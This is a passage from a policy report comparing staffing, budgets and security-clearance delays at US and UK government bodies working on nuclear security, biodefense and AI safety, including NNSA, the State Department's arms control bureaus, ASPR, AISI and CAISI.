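The vacancy rate could soon fall sharply without any new hiring. The American Nuclear Society's *GAO* (2026) reports that the office now proposes a staff of 950. With its current 856 employees, only 10 percent of posts would then be vacant. A lower target is reasonable if the office has less to do, but officials told GAO in March 2026 that they did not plan to reduce the work to match any change in staff numbers. In 2024, when the office had over 400 more people than it has now, GAO had already found that understaffing and poor workforce management had caused delays, cost overruns and workplace accidents.

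### Laboratory buildings without a staffing plan

The contractors do their own hiring, but they need planning too. In July 2024 NNSA completed an internal 20-year plan for science and engineering at its sites. The plan listed 46 investments in facilities, mostly at the three weapons laboratories, and ranked them by importance and urgency. The projects range from renovating old research reactors to constructing new buildings for experiments.

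A 2022 review called for a plan that covered people as well as buildings. NNSA collected initial estimates of the scientists, equipment and materials each site would need, but GAO found in July 2026 that NNSA had never fully assessed them and did not intend to. Officials said they had focused on facilities to meet a deadline for another document. In response to GAO's recommendation, NNSA has since outlined steps to analyze its workforce needs.

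A new plutonium research facility is of little use without people trained to handle the material, and they can't get much practice until they have somewhere to work. If several facilities open in the same few years, the laboratories may also compete for the same specialists. The contractor model lets a laboratory offer higher pay, but it cannot quickly increase the number of experienced plutonium scientists.

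### Weapons work and nonproliferation work

NNSA's headcount includes people who do very different work. Most of the agency's money goes to maintaining, modernizing and producing warheads. A much smaller part pays for removing weapons material from civilian reactors, catching smugglers, detecting secret nuclear tests and helping international inspectors. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $27.4 billion for weapons and $2.4 billion for nonproliferation and counterterrorism.

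The weapons request was 35 percent higher than the 2026 budget. The nonproliferation account rose by 1 percent overall. Funding for its core programs fell by 10 percent, while funding for nuclear emergency response and counterterrorism grew by 29 percent. Some of the decrease is less severe than it looks, because the program that secures nuclear material abroad expected to keep spending money left over from 2026, and another program was transferring some of its facilities to the weapons account.

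Williams argues that weapons work and nonproliferation do not compete. Modern weapons deter attacks and reassure allies, he says, while securing nuclear material keeps it from terrorists and hostile states, which strengthens deterrence. His deputy for nonproliferation, Matthew Napoli, added that a country needs its own weapons program to recognize another's. Experts from the laboratories helped remove highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan and dismantle Libya's nuclear program, and much of their skill came from working on American warheads. If they are right, hiring a weapons scientist can help with both deterrence and nonproliferation.

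Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, called the request completely lopsided. She thinks the administration is neglecting the programs that keep weapons and material out of other countries' hands while citing the threat of proliferation to justify a war with Iran. Weapons work and nonproliferation work compete for limited money and federal posts, even if their goals agree. Trump questioned the need for more weapons on the day of the 2025 firings, telling reporters that the country already had enough to destroy the world many times over.

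Much of the disagreement is about whether a newer and larger arsenal makes war less likely. People who believe it deters Russia and China will see another warhead engineer as a gain in safety, while those who expect the two countries to respond by building more weapons may see even a skilled engineer as a loss. This question matters more now that NNSA's priorities have shifted. Williams told Congress that the agency would no longer define itself solely by scientific care of the stockpile and would focus on production. His plans include making at least 100 plutonium cores for warheads at Los Alamos by the end of 2028.

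Some weapons staff reduce risk whatever one thinks of deterrence. As long as the United States has warheads, somebody has to prevent accidents and theft, and the officials who check security at the sites do that whether the arsenal grows or shrinks. The case for hiring is still clearest in nonproliferation, where the results do not depend on a theory of deterrence. NNSA has removed or confirmed the disposal of more than seven metric tons of civilian highly enriched uranium and plutonium, enough for several hundred weapons. It has also converted 111 research reactors and isotope plants to safer fuel or verified that they had shut down.

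Williams set a target of 100 recruits without specifying how many would do this work. Murray said the nonproliferation office had laid off staff and cut programs in 2025, and asked Napoli whether it was back to its former strength now that Congress had restored its funding. Napoli answered that he was still evaluating what the office needed.

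## The State Department's arms control staff

The State Department has far fewer arms control staff than NNSA has officials. It had 440 arms control positions in 2004, according to GAO's *State Department* (2009). The need for these staff also depends on foreign governments, because a treaty negotiation can occupy dozens of specialists for a year or two, and then one side may refuse to talk for a decade.

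### What the staff do

Negotiators work out what the United States wants from a treaty, draft the text and argue over its wording with the other side. In June 2026 the State Department was recruiting a negotiator to plan strategy for talks with Russia, China and other countries, and to make sure American proposals were credible and consistent with US nuclear policy.

Verification staff design ways for countries to check each other's compliance, such as inspections and data exchanges, and then assess the evidence. Before the 2025 reorganization, one office coordinated the annual compliance report, managed a verification fund and helped develop new methods, according to the State Department job notice *Public Affairs Specialist*.

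Others serve on delegations. The State Department's list of meetings that officers from a single office attended in 2008 includes the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Conference on Disarmament, reviews of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and several groups of UN experts. Much of this work continues when no new treaty is expected.

Most of the staff are civil servants, who can spend decades on one subject. Only 48 of the 440 positions in 2004 were for Foreign Service officers, the career diplomats who change posts every few years. Diplomats had good reason to avoid these jobs, since about 12 percent of those in the nonproliferation bureau won promotion in 2004 and 2005, compared with 40 percent a year in the regional bureaus. The department therefore relies on a few hundred civil servants for its knowledge of past negotiations, and it is hard to replace them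 with diplomats from elsewhere.

### From independent agency to bureau

From 1961 the United States had a separate Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). The State Department inspector general's *Inspection of the Bureau of Verification and Compliance* (2004) credits it with enormous success, including the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Congress abolished ACDA in a 1998 law, and the State Department absorbed its work in April 1999. The department created one bureau for arms control and another for nonproliferation. Members of Congress worried about verification, so verification soon got its own bureau.

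By 2004 the inspector general had found unclear lines of authority and very uneven workloads. The nonproliferation staff were overworked, while some arms control staff were embarrassed at how little they had to do. The inspector general recommended merging the two bureaus, which the department did in 2005 and 2006. It also enlarged the verification bureau, which took over the implementation of arms control treaties with Russia. According to the Arms Control Association's *State Dept. Restructures Arms Control Bureaus*, the department argued that the old structure belonged to a time when the United States spent years negotiating with the Soviet Union. The department wanted more people working to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and hostile states.

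| Positions in the affected bureaus | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil service | 313 | 307 |
| Foreign Service | 48 | 43 |
| Staff on loan, military personnel and interns | 48 | 44 |
| Contracted employees | 30 | 40 |
| Total, including one unassigned post in 2004 | 440 | 434 |

The total number of positions barely changed, but more of them were vacant. The vacancy rate rose from 10 to 17 percent in the civil service and from 17 to 28 percent in the Foreign Service, so the number of people at work fell from roughly 400 to 370. GAO's counts begin five years after ACDA closed, so they cannot show how many specialists left because of the 1999 merger.

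In 2005, the department wanted to keep its experienced staff but set no target for doing so. Some senior officials told GAO that several offices had lost a lot of expertise. The office that dealt with the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lost 9 of its 14 staff, which limited its ability to monitor the technical help the IAEA gives to member countries. In fiscal 2006, 12 percent of the merged bureau's civil servants left, while the department as a whole typically lost about 8 percent a year.

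The merger also failed to move people to where the work was. The panel in charge, at first made up entirely of political appointees, never received a workload study that the personnel bureau had finished in 2004. A 2006 review found that three former nonproliferation offices still had heavy workloads. Many staff thought the arms control offices that had moved to the verification bureau still had too little to do.

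In 2010 the Obama administration moved several offices back out of the merged bureau and combined arms control and verification. *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* (Kimball, 2025) counts four such reshuffles between the late 1990s and 2025.

### The layoffs of July 2025

Secretary of State Marco Rubio merged the two bureaus again in July 2025 to form the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation (ACN). On 11 July the department began dismissing 1,107 civil servants and 246 Foreign Service officers, according to Reuters' *US State Dept to fire 1,350 staffers in diplomatic overhaul* (2025). Those figures cover the whole department and do not separate out the arms control specialists.

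The State Department eliminated its entire Multilateral Nuclear Affairs team, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump, Laureates Agree*. The team had led American work in international disarmament bodies. The Steady State (2025), a group of former national security officials, wrote that nobody with the necessary experience would be left to guide that work. It also reported the closure of the office that led efforts to contain nuclear threats from Iran and North Korea. Alex Bell, a former State Department official, said the department had cut key experts on nuclear testing, verification and ending the production of fissile material for weapons. Her comments appeared in a news report that OAIMA, a trade association, republished.

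A dismissed adviser on chemical and biological weapons described a similar loss in The Foreign Service Journal (2025). The adviser, a scientist with a doctorate, had managed programs worth more than $50 million. The department kept the office on its organization chart because the law required it to exist, but eliminated virtually all its working-level federal posts. Comparable offices in the same bureau lost nobody. These accounts come from critics and someone who lost a job, but they agree that the department removed whole teams. Losing a whole team may leave a bureau with nobody who knows that team's subject, whereas a bureau that loses one person in ten from every office can usually still cover each subject.

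More than one bureau now handles verification. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary in charge of arms control, told senators in March 2026 that ACN is responsible for nuclear arms control and for enforcing the bans on chemical and biological weapons (DiNanno 2026, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*). He credited the new Bureau of Emerging Threats with an inspection of a Chinese station in Antarctica, the first American inspection there since 2012. His account of ACN did not mention the annual compliance report or the verification fund.

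DiNanno also wants ACN to create an AI system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention "in the very near term". The convention has never had an inspection system, so this would be difficult even for a full staff, and the department has just dismissed some of its biological weapons experts.

The merger itself may have done little harm. Two former officials, Schwartz and Wier (2025), pointed out in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans for Reorganizing the State Department* that both old bureaus had offices for biological weapons and for multilateral nuclear affairs. They thought funding and support for the staff would matter much more than the number of bureaus. By that standard, the layoffs, which came three weeks after they published this, are the more serious problem.

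ACN's budget doesn't show how many specialists remain. The State Department's *Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) gives ACN $18.4 million for fiscal 2026, compared with $30.0 million for its two predecessors in 2025. The 39 percent drop may partly reflect the move of administrative work to a new executive office, which has $11.2 million and serves ACN and its sister bureaus. The department also pays most salaries from a central account, so a bureau could lose many staff without its own budget line changing.

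### The Bureau of Emerging Threats

The same reorganization created the Bureau of Emerging Threats, which the department formally launched in March 2026. It has offices for cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, disruptive technology, space security and threat assessment, according to teiss' *us government launches new bureau to track cyber threats*. DiNanno told senators that the bureau leads the department's work on AI threats to national security. It is supposed to promote American AI security as an international standard and penalize adversaries who use AI maliciously. Its first head is Anny Vu, a diplomat who had recently run the US embassy in Beijing, according to Christians for Israel's *US State Department launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*.

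Schwartz and Wier expected the bureau to build on the work of a Biden-era special envoy for AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. But the July 2025 layoffs, eight months before the bureau's launch, largely eliminated the envoy's office and a related science office, whose staff had been due to join the department's cyber bureau. They included AI specialists and scientists with doctorates who worked on quantum technology, according to Nextgov's *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements* (2025). The department therefore lost people with expertise the new bureau needed.

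Expert Insights' *US Launches Bureau Of Emerging Threats to Address AI, Cyber, and Space* noted that the department did not disclose the bureau's staffing at the launch. The bureau has $4.3 million for fiscal 2026, excluding salaries, and the department requested $3.8 million for 2027. The department also requested 32 new civil service posts, but some would go to DiNanno's office and the bureau that handles arms sales.

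In August 2026 the State Department advertised a post in the bureau's front office, mainly to its existing employees. Candidates needed experience in foreign policy on new threats and in improving how a bureau runs, but not a technical degree. This is only one post, and the technology office may hire differently. Recruiting internally takes nobody from an AI company or nonprofit. But a diplomat who used to work on trade needs someone to explain the technology, and the department dismissed people who could have done so.

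### Whether to keep experts between treaties

The 2004 figures illustrate the case against keeping a large standing staff. The department had 22 people in three offices working on strategic arms talks with Russia when there was little to negotiate. A senior official told GAO that the merger had cut this to four people in one office, and presented the cut as an improvement. Experts with nothing to negotiate could instead track smugglers or help other countries control their exports. More American negotiators also would not make Russia or China willing to talk, and Schwartz and Wier regard those governments' lack of interest as the real barrier to progress.

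Those who want to keep the experts reply that the department cannot replace them quickly once talks resume. A treaty's text records what two countries agreed, but people who took part in the talks also know what each side refused and why, and which inspection rules caused trouble later. The negotiator's job advertised in June 2026 required experience negotiating with foreign governments on arms control and a year of work at the level of the second-highest ordinary civil service grade. Few people outside government could have gained that experience.

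The State Department evidently did not need to keep 22 specialists on standby to conclude New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev agreed to begin negotiations in April 2009 and signed the treaty a year later, although the department's office for strategic talks had shrunk to four people only a few years earlier.

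But the negotiators could draw on a great deal of current knowledge. The earlier START treaty remained in force until December 2009, and inspectors from each country had been visiting the other's missile bases since the mid-1990s. The verification bureau, which handled START for the State Department, had grown from 126 to 143 positions in the merger. The department had cut its idle negotiators and kept the people who dealt with inspections. GAO published its report in July 2009, during the talks, so its figures do not show how many people joined the delegation or where they came from.

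The next negotiation would start from a weaker position. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, and its inspections had stopped in March 2020. DiNanno wants future agreements to cover China as well as Russia's shorter-range weapons. New START limited neither. The United States has never had a treaty that allowed it to inspect Chinese nuclear forces, and warheads in storage are harder to count than missiles in silos. The argument for keeping verification specialists is therefore stronger now than it was in 2005. They may already have work to do, because State Department officials told the Arms Control Association that they had been holding quiet talks on Chinese nuclear forces and nuclear testing. Bell said the department had dismissed its experts on testing, among other subjects.

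Keeping such people would cost little. The department expects its 32 new posts to cost $9.2 million a year, or about $290,000 each. At that rate, the 18 positions it cut from strategic talks after 2004 would cost about $5 million a year today, roughly a five-thousandth of what NNSA has requested for weapons. The bigger drawback is that these specialists could be doing other work, and the department can reduce it by giving them some of that work between treaties. ACN finished negotiating five civil nuclear agreements in little more than six months. Such agreements are very different from counting warheads, but they give staff practice in negotiating with foreign governments.

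Some expertise could also survive outside government, and the Arms Control Association's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* calls for new sources of support to maintain it there. A former negotiator at a university can teach and study old treaties, though she would no longer see classified evidence about the weapons a new treaty would have to cover. Government experts have that evidence, but Schwartz and Wier write that special envoys from outside the arms control bureaus have often led important negotiations and have sometimes ignored the specialists' advice.

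## The three workforces counted on one basis

By the widest count, the American nuclear employers have nearly 300 people for every one at the UK and US AI institutes. The ratio falls to about two and a half to one when the count covers only government employees whose main task is preventing a catastrophe. Most of the difference comes from whether the count includes contractor staff and whether it includes people who build and maintain warheads.

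### An estimate for CAISSI

CAISI publishes no headcount, so its size has to be estimated from its budget. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 posts in 2026 for all of NIST's AI work, which includes CAISI. NIST puts CAISI's base budget at $11 million and requests about $16 million more to add 34 posts, or roughly $472,000 per post, including equipment and outside contracts. If existing posts cost the same, $11 million would pay for about 23 people.

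The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, assumes a lower cost of about $350,000 per technical employee, including overheads. At that rate, the center's $15 million for 2026, which includes its loan, would pay for at most 43 people, with nothing left for computing or outside experts.

Transformer wrote that AISI has more than three times the center's staff. That implies the center has fewer than 67 people if Transformer counted all of AISI's roughly 200 staff, or about 33 at most if it counted only the 100 or so technical staff.

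A range of 23 to 43 is therefore reasonable, and it overlaps with the outside estimate of 20 to 30 full-time staff. The comparisons below use 30. The true number may be lower, since ABC News reported in November that staff had left the center but did not say how many. This uncertainty hardly affects a comparison between fields, because AISI employs most of the people in the AI total.

### The headcounts

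NNSA's contractors are the largest group by far. NNSA's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* puts their number at about 65,500, between the two figures GAO gave in 2026.

| Employer | Date | Number | Who is in it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | June 2026 | About 200 | All staff, over 100 of them technical | AISI job advert |
| CAISSI | 2026 | 23–43 | Estimate from its budget | NIST and IFP |
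| ASPR | January 2026 | About 915 | Federal staff and uniformed officers | HHS shutdown plan |
| ASPR with responders on call | December 2025 | 4,679 | Everyone in its personnel records | Becker's Hospital Review |
| BARDA and the national stockpile | Fiscal 2026 | 449 | Budgeted posts, all within ASPR | ASPR |
| CDC | December 2025 | 9,769 | All staff, whatever they work on | Becker's Hospital Review |
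| NNSA | March 2026 | 1,755 | Federal staff | GAO |
| NNSA's contractors | 2025 | About 65,500 | Workers at laboratories, plants and other sites | NNSA |
| State Department arms control bureaus | 2008 | About 370 | Filled positions | GAO |

The State Department figure is the least reliable. It is 18 years old, and the department has since dismissed whole teams, so the current number is probably lower. NNSA's federal total probably leaves out the agents who transport warheads and the staff of the Navy's reactor program, because NNSA pays both groups from separate accounts.

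The table omits six other public employers that belong in a full count, because the sizes given here are orders of magnitude, without a dated source for each. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters nuclear, chemical and biological weapons for the Pentagon, has roughly two thousand civilian and military staff. The US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick has several hundred. In Britain, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Atomic Weapons Establishment and the UK Health Security Agency each employ several thousand people. The European Commission's AI Office has somewhat more than a hundred.

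Including the AI Office would raise the AI total by about half, although many of its staff write rules for ordinary products or promote the European AI industry. The UK Health Security Agency alone could roughly double the biodefense total. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes British warheads, would add proportionally much less to the nuclear total, which is already close to 70,000.

### Which choices change the answer

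Counting contractors changes the comparison most, because it makes NNSA's workforce 38 times as large. Yet the difference between government and contractor staff is partly legal. When Britain's Ministry of Defence took the Atomic Weapons Establishment back from a private consortium in 2021, thousands of people moved into the public sector but kept doing the same work.

Including contractors also exaggerates how much larger the nuclear effort is, because it treats the fields unequally. NNSA counts the scientists at Los Alamos because they work at a government-owned site. ASPR's headcount leaves out scientists at drug companies, even if they spend all their time on a smallpox drug that BARDA is paying for. AISI's grants to more than 60 outside research teams raise the same problem on a smaller scale.

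Counting the on-call doctors and nurses makes the largest difference to ASPR's total, raising it about fivefold. Adding CDC would triple that higher total.

It matters less whether one counts funded or filled posts. Even NNSA's 2020 study called for only 35 percent more posts than the agency has people. New posts can also take time to fill. NIST expects the 34 posts it wants for the center to be vacant for about a quarter of their first year, and so to provide the work of only 25 full-time employees that year.

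Counting only technical staff halves AISI's headcount but would probably reduce CAISI's much less. Of the 34 posts NIST requested, 29 are for scientists, engineers and other specialists, and five are for managers and administrators. CAISI can use NIST's personnel and purchasing offices, while AISI has to do more of this work itself. If CAISI's present staff have the same mix, AISI has nearly seven times as many staff overall but about four times as many technical staff.

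IFP's cost model assumes six to ten technical employees for each support worker, which IFP describes as in line with AISI. AISI's own figures give a ratio closer to one to one. The two ratios may be compatible if IFP does not count policy staff as support, but the difference shows why a technical headcount at one institute is not comparable with a total headcount at another.

### The broad and narrow ratios

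The broad count below includes everyone at AISI, CAISI, ASPR, NNSA and the State Department's arms control bureaus. It leaves out the CDC because most of its work has little to do with preparing for a catastrophe.

The narrow count includes only people whose main task is preventing a catastrophe or limiting the deaths from one. In biodefense, these are the staff who develop and buy medicines for an epidemic or an attack and those who maintain the stockpile. In the nuclear field, they are the arms control staff and the part of NNSA that works on nonproliferation and counterterrorism. That part accounted for 11 percent of NNSA's combined spending on weapons and nonproliferation in fiscal 2025. If it also has 11 percent of the staff, as assumed in the table, that is about 190 officials and 7,200 contractor employees.

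| What is counted | AI | Biodefense | Nuclear | Biodefense staff per AI worker | Nuclear staff per AI worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, with contractors and responders on call | 230 | 4,679 | 67,600 | 20 | 290 |
| Broad, regular government staff only | 230 | 915 | 2,100 | 4 | 9 |
| Narrow, with nuclear contractors | 230 | 449 | 7,800 | 2 | 34 |
| Narrow, government staff only | 230 | 449 | 560 | 2 | 2.5 |

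The ratio between the biodefense and AI workforces falls tenfold, from 20 to 2. The ratio between the nuclear and AI workforces falls by a similar factor if contractors are included, and by a factor of more than a hundred if they are not. The NNSA estimate is rough because much of the weapons budget goes to building factories, which may need fewer people per dollar than nonproliferation work. A larger nonproliferation share would raise both narrow nuclear ratios.

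Some exclusions are debatable. More than 2,200 guards at NNSA's sites protect warheads and nuclear material from theft. NNSA pays for them from its weapons budget, but their job is to prevent a catastrophe. Including all of them would raise the narrow ratio with contractors from 34 to about 43. Someone who believes that a modern arsenal prevents war would also include the warhead engineers, which would restore most of the original gap.

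The narrow count leaves out the ASPR employees who manage hospital grants because the preparation these grants fund is also useful every year for storms and accidents. A hospital that has trained its staff for emergencies will save lives in a pandemic, so these employees do reduce the harm, and the decision to exclude them is less clear-cut. Even the broad count of regular ASPR staff would raise the biodefense ratio only to four.

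The AI figure is generous in comparison because it includes everyone at both institutes. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) gave the center five areas of focus, including spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI and tracking competition with China. The AI Security Institute also studies how AI might influence people's views, which is a serious subject but may never involve a catastrophe. If only half of the 230 people qualified, there would be four biodefense workers and five nuclear officials for each person who did.

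Combining the two countries also makes the American AI effort look larger than it is, because nearly all the AI workers in the table are British and all the others are American. Even on the narrow count, which excludes contractors, the US government has 449 people in biodefense and about 560 in nuclear work, roughly 15 and 19 times as many as the 30 or so at CAISI. The combined ratio of about two depends on including AISI.

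### Growth since 2023

Government work on AI safety has grown quickly from almost nothing in 2023, but nearly all of the growth was in Britain. FedScoop reports that the American center's regular budget has stayed the same for three fiscal years. In September, NIST (2026) stated on the center's careers page that neither the team that assesses leading models nor the partnerships team was hiring.

In biodefense, the size of ASPR's permanent staff has changed little, while CDC has shrunk by about a quarter. NNSA's federal workforce is slightly smaller than it was in 2024. It has lost 236 people since its peak, about as many as AISI and CAISI employ together. Across the three fields, government may have no more people working on these risks than it did in 2023, even though its AI workforce has grown several times over.

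The transfer of the Savannah River Site to NNSA from the Energy Department's cleanup office can account for the whole increase in NNSA contractors, from over 55,000 in 2024 to about 65,500. The transfer added about 13,000 people, and without them the total would be about 52,500. They were already working for the government, so the transfer did not add anyone to the nuclear field.

If Congress agrees, the 34 posts requested for the center could roughly double its staff. In June, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) described an increase in the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million, a million more than in the budget submission. By then, House appropriators had proposed slightly less than the president requested for NIST's laboratory programs as a whole. NIST could still give the center the full increase, but it would have to take the money from elsewhere in its laboratories.

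### What a small workforce can mean

A field may have few government staff because others do the work. AI companies employ their own safety researchers, and when IFP estimates the staff needed for some of the center's research, it assumes outsiders can do much of it. IFP also expects the center to develop tests for nuclear, chemical and biological dangers with departments that already have the experts. NNSA has begun assessing how AI models could help spread nuclear weapons knowledge, so the nuclear total already includes some people who work on AI risk.

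The type of work also affects how many people a government needs. A warhead contains parts that age, and replacing them takes factories, guards and specialized drivers. Testing AI models takes computers and a few dozen people who know what to look for. Even a government that considered nuclear and AI risks equally serious would employ far more people for nuclear work.

For the same reason, scaling an AI institute to the size of its country can be misleading. Testing a model costs about the same whether the government doing it serves 70 million people or 340 million. IFP calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year on its center if it matched the share of the government budget that Britain spends on its own, but having a larger budget is not a reason to spend more. The US may have other good reasons to do so, for example because the leading companies are American.

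Comparing an agency's resources with its own estimated needs gives better evidence of neglect. NNSA has about 74 percent of the staff that it estimated in a 2020 study it would need by now. ASPR has 78 percent of its reduced target for on-call responders. CAISI has $15 million, which is 18 percent of the $84 million that IFP thinks it needs to carry out all its tasks under the president's AI Action Plan, and 58 percent of the $26 million for a minimal version.

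NNSA's estimate is more reliable than IFP's, because GAO has endorsed NNSA's method, while IFP is campaigning for a larger center. IFP's estimate also covers a very long list of tasks, including international standards work that has little to do with catastrophe. But the center cannot afford even the minimal version, which would do little more than run basic tests and set basic standards. The American shortage in AI is therefore real, but it amounts to tens of people and tens of millions of dollars, far less than a ratio of 290 to one would suggest.

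## Security clearances and the wait to start work

Someone who accepts a government job that needs a security clearance may wait months before she can do all of the work. In early 2026, a Top Secret clearance in the United States took about five months on average. How much a field loses from these delays depends on how many of its jobs need a clearance, what recruits do while they wait, and which nationalities can apply.

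### From sponsorship to access

Before someone can apply for a clearance, an agency or contractor must decide that a post requires one and sponsor the person it has chosen. The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, money and foreign contacts. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) cites officials as saying that the form usually takes 3 to 10 days to complete and that correcting mistakes takes another 2 to 5. One agency found errors in half of its applications.

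Investigators check records and interview people who know the applicant. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95 percent of federal background investigations. An official then weighs the findings and decides whether to approve the applicant, a step called adjudication. Even at their own clearance level, holders may see a document only if they need it for their work, and some intelligence requires separate permission. Automated record checks continue for as long as the person holds the clearance.

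An employee who changes agencies should be able to take her clearance with her. Within the Defense Department, the transfer takes up to two days, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials in charge of vetting reform. Moves between departments are harder to judge. GAO reported in 2024 that the intelligence director's office, which oversees clearances, lacked reliable data on how often agencies accept each other's clearance decisions.

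### The levels in each country

Most US agencies use Secret clearances and, for information whose disclosure would do more damage, Top Secret clearances. The Energy Department has its own clearances, L and Q, because a separate law protects Restricted Data, which is information about nuclear weapons design. Q gives access to the most sensitive Restricted Data, and L only to the least sensitive. L requires the same tier of investigation as Secret, and Q the same tier as Top Secret.

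In Britain, the Security Check (SC) allows regular access to secret material, and Developed Vetting (DV) to top secret material. A simpler Counter Terrorist Check covers people who work near sensitive sites or public figures. SC normally takes weeks, while DV takes months.

### How long the American process takes

| Applicants | Level | Average days | Period | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
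| All federal agencies | Secret tier, including L | 85 | January–March 2026 | Fastest 90 percent |
| All federal agencies | Top Secret tier, including Q | 148 | January–March 2026 | Fastest 90 percent |
| Energy Department contractors | L | About 93–110 | Months of 2025 | Fastest 90 percent |
| Energy Department contractors | Q | 153 in one month, 187 in another | 2025 | Fastest 90 percent |
| Defense contractors | Secret | 197 | Reported September 2026 | All |
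| Defense contractors | Top Secret | 243 | Reported September 2026 | All |

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives the government-wide figures and sets targets of 40 and 75 days. The Energy Department's figures come from the slides of NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors that discusses industrial security, and the figures for defense contractors come from the trade site ClearanceJobs. The Energy Department and contractor figures look much worse partly because they include the slowest tenth of cases, which older statistics leave out.

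The average processing time for Top Secret cases across government fell by a third in six months, from 220 days in the summer of 2025 to 148. Much of the improvement came from faster investigations. But as DCSA finished old investigations, cases piled up with the officials who decide whether to grant clearances. By early 2026, about 12,000 defense contractor cases were backlogged at that stage, and by September deciding on a contractor's Top Secret clearance took 126 days, longer than the investigation.

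Energy Department contractors also wait longer for clearances than they did a few years ago. ClearanceJobs reported in early 2023 that their Top Secret tier cases were taking 109 days.

### What GAO found wrong with the reform

The older figures call for caution because GAO found in 2025 that 36 of the 42 processing-time statistics it examined, which covered seven agencies in one quarter of 2024, were inaccurate. DCSA was supposed to drop the slowest tenth of cases once and average the rest, but it dropped the slowest cases again at each stage, which made the process look faster than it was. The error affected the figures for 95 percent of clearances from 2020 to 2024. DCSA has since corrected its method, so the recent fall in waiting times is probably real. GAO also found that official processing times left out up to 15 days that applicants spent filling in and correcting forms. Officials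 planned to start counting those days in fiscal 2026.

The government began its reform of vetting in 2018 and meant to finish by the end of fiscal 2026. It now expects to finish two years later. In testimony to Congress, Alissa Czyz, a GAO director, blamed part of the delay on a new computer system for background investigations (Czyz (2026), in *Personnel Vetting*). The Defense Department had planned to complete the system in 2019. It had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and the older ones by the end of fiscal 2024, and expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. GAO now trusts the cost estimate but not the schedule, because managers have not worked out which tasks would delay the whole project if they ran late.

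Some parts of the reform already work. Software can now approve simple cases, which lets some people in moderate-risk jobs start more than 20 days sooner, according to the previous quarter's edition of the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). A DCSA official has also said that advanced AI can shorten parts of the process from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). But if AI speeds up investigations and not decisions, it could simply lengthen the queue for decisions.

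### Two examples of what a wait costs

The number of people waiting for a clearance at any time is the yearly number of hires multiplied by the wait in years. If an agency hires 50 people a year at a steady rate and each waits six months, 25 people are waiting at any time (50 × 0.5). Halving the wait would cut that number to about 12. Hiring 100 people a year would raise it to 50, even if each clearance still took six months.

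A researcher who joins an agency for two years and spends the first six months waiting for a clearance, with enough unclassified work to be half as productive as usual, loses three months of work, or an eighth of her appointment. If she had nothing useful to do while she waited, she would lose a quarter. A permanent employee who also spent six months at half productivity but stayed for 20 years would lose just over 1 percent. Long waits therefore do the most damage to agencies that rely on short appointments.

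The field may lose less from the wait than the agency does. If a recruit keeps her job at an AI safety nonprofit until her clearance arrives, the field loses only the extra value she would have added in government. If she resigns first and doesn't work while she waits, the field loses all the work she would have done in that time. A recruit who is new to the field and works at a bank while waiting may decide to stay there instead of entering the field.

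### The queue at the US cybersecurity agency

In September 2026, Nick Andersen, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, said that about 250 people the agency had screened and hired were waiting for clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). The agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, had lost about a third of its staff in the first year of the Trump administration. In June, the homeland security secretary had promised to refill about 600 jobs.

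If the 250 recruits all needed Top Secret clearances and waited the government-wide average of 148 days, the agency would lose about 100 person-years of work. The arithmetic in Example 1 would also imply that the agency was hiring about 600 people a year. But that assumes a steady queue, and the 250 may be a first wave of recruits, since the agency had only recently begun to rebuild. Andersen did not say how long they had waited or which clearance level they needed. The number still matters for AI because the agency now helps test models.

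### Nuclear, biodefense and AI jobs

Nuclear weapons work depends most on clearances. In 2025, contractors across the Energy Department received about 9,300 first-time decisions at the Top Secret tier and about 2,100 at the Secret tier. At average waits of 153 to 187 days, the Top Secret decisions imply that roughly 3,900 to 4,700 people were waiting at any one time, though some of them were outside the weapons program. That is more than twice NNSA's federal staff. New physicists at a laboratory can do unclassified research while they wait, but they cannot see warhead designs.

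Arms control specialists typically need a clearance too, because they use intelligence on other countries' weapons. The State Department can therefore rebuild a team it has dismissed only as quickly as it can find people who already hold clearances or get others cleared.

Many biodefense jobs can start without a security clearance. A public health adviser who helps a state plan for an epidemic, or a specialist who buys vaccines, can do most of the work with unclassified information. A smaller group, such as people who assess which pathogens a hostile country might use, need classified information for much of theirs. The ASPR staff with top-secret clearance who received layoff notices in October 2025 were in this group, and their successors could wait about five months to read the same intelligence.

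AI testing began largely outside classified work. Early testers studied commercial models and could publish some of their methods. Vetting requirements at the AI Security Institute still vary by role, and it tells candidates that some jobs need no national security vetting. In her first week, a new tester can measure how well a model writes software. She may need a clearance later, for instance to compare a model's advice on making a pathogen with what the intelligence services know.

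### The executive order of June 2026

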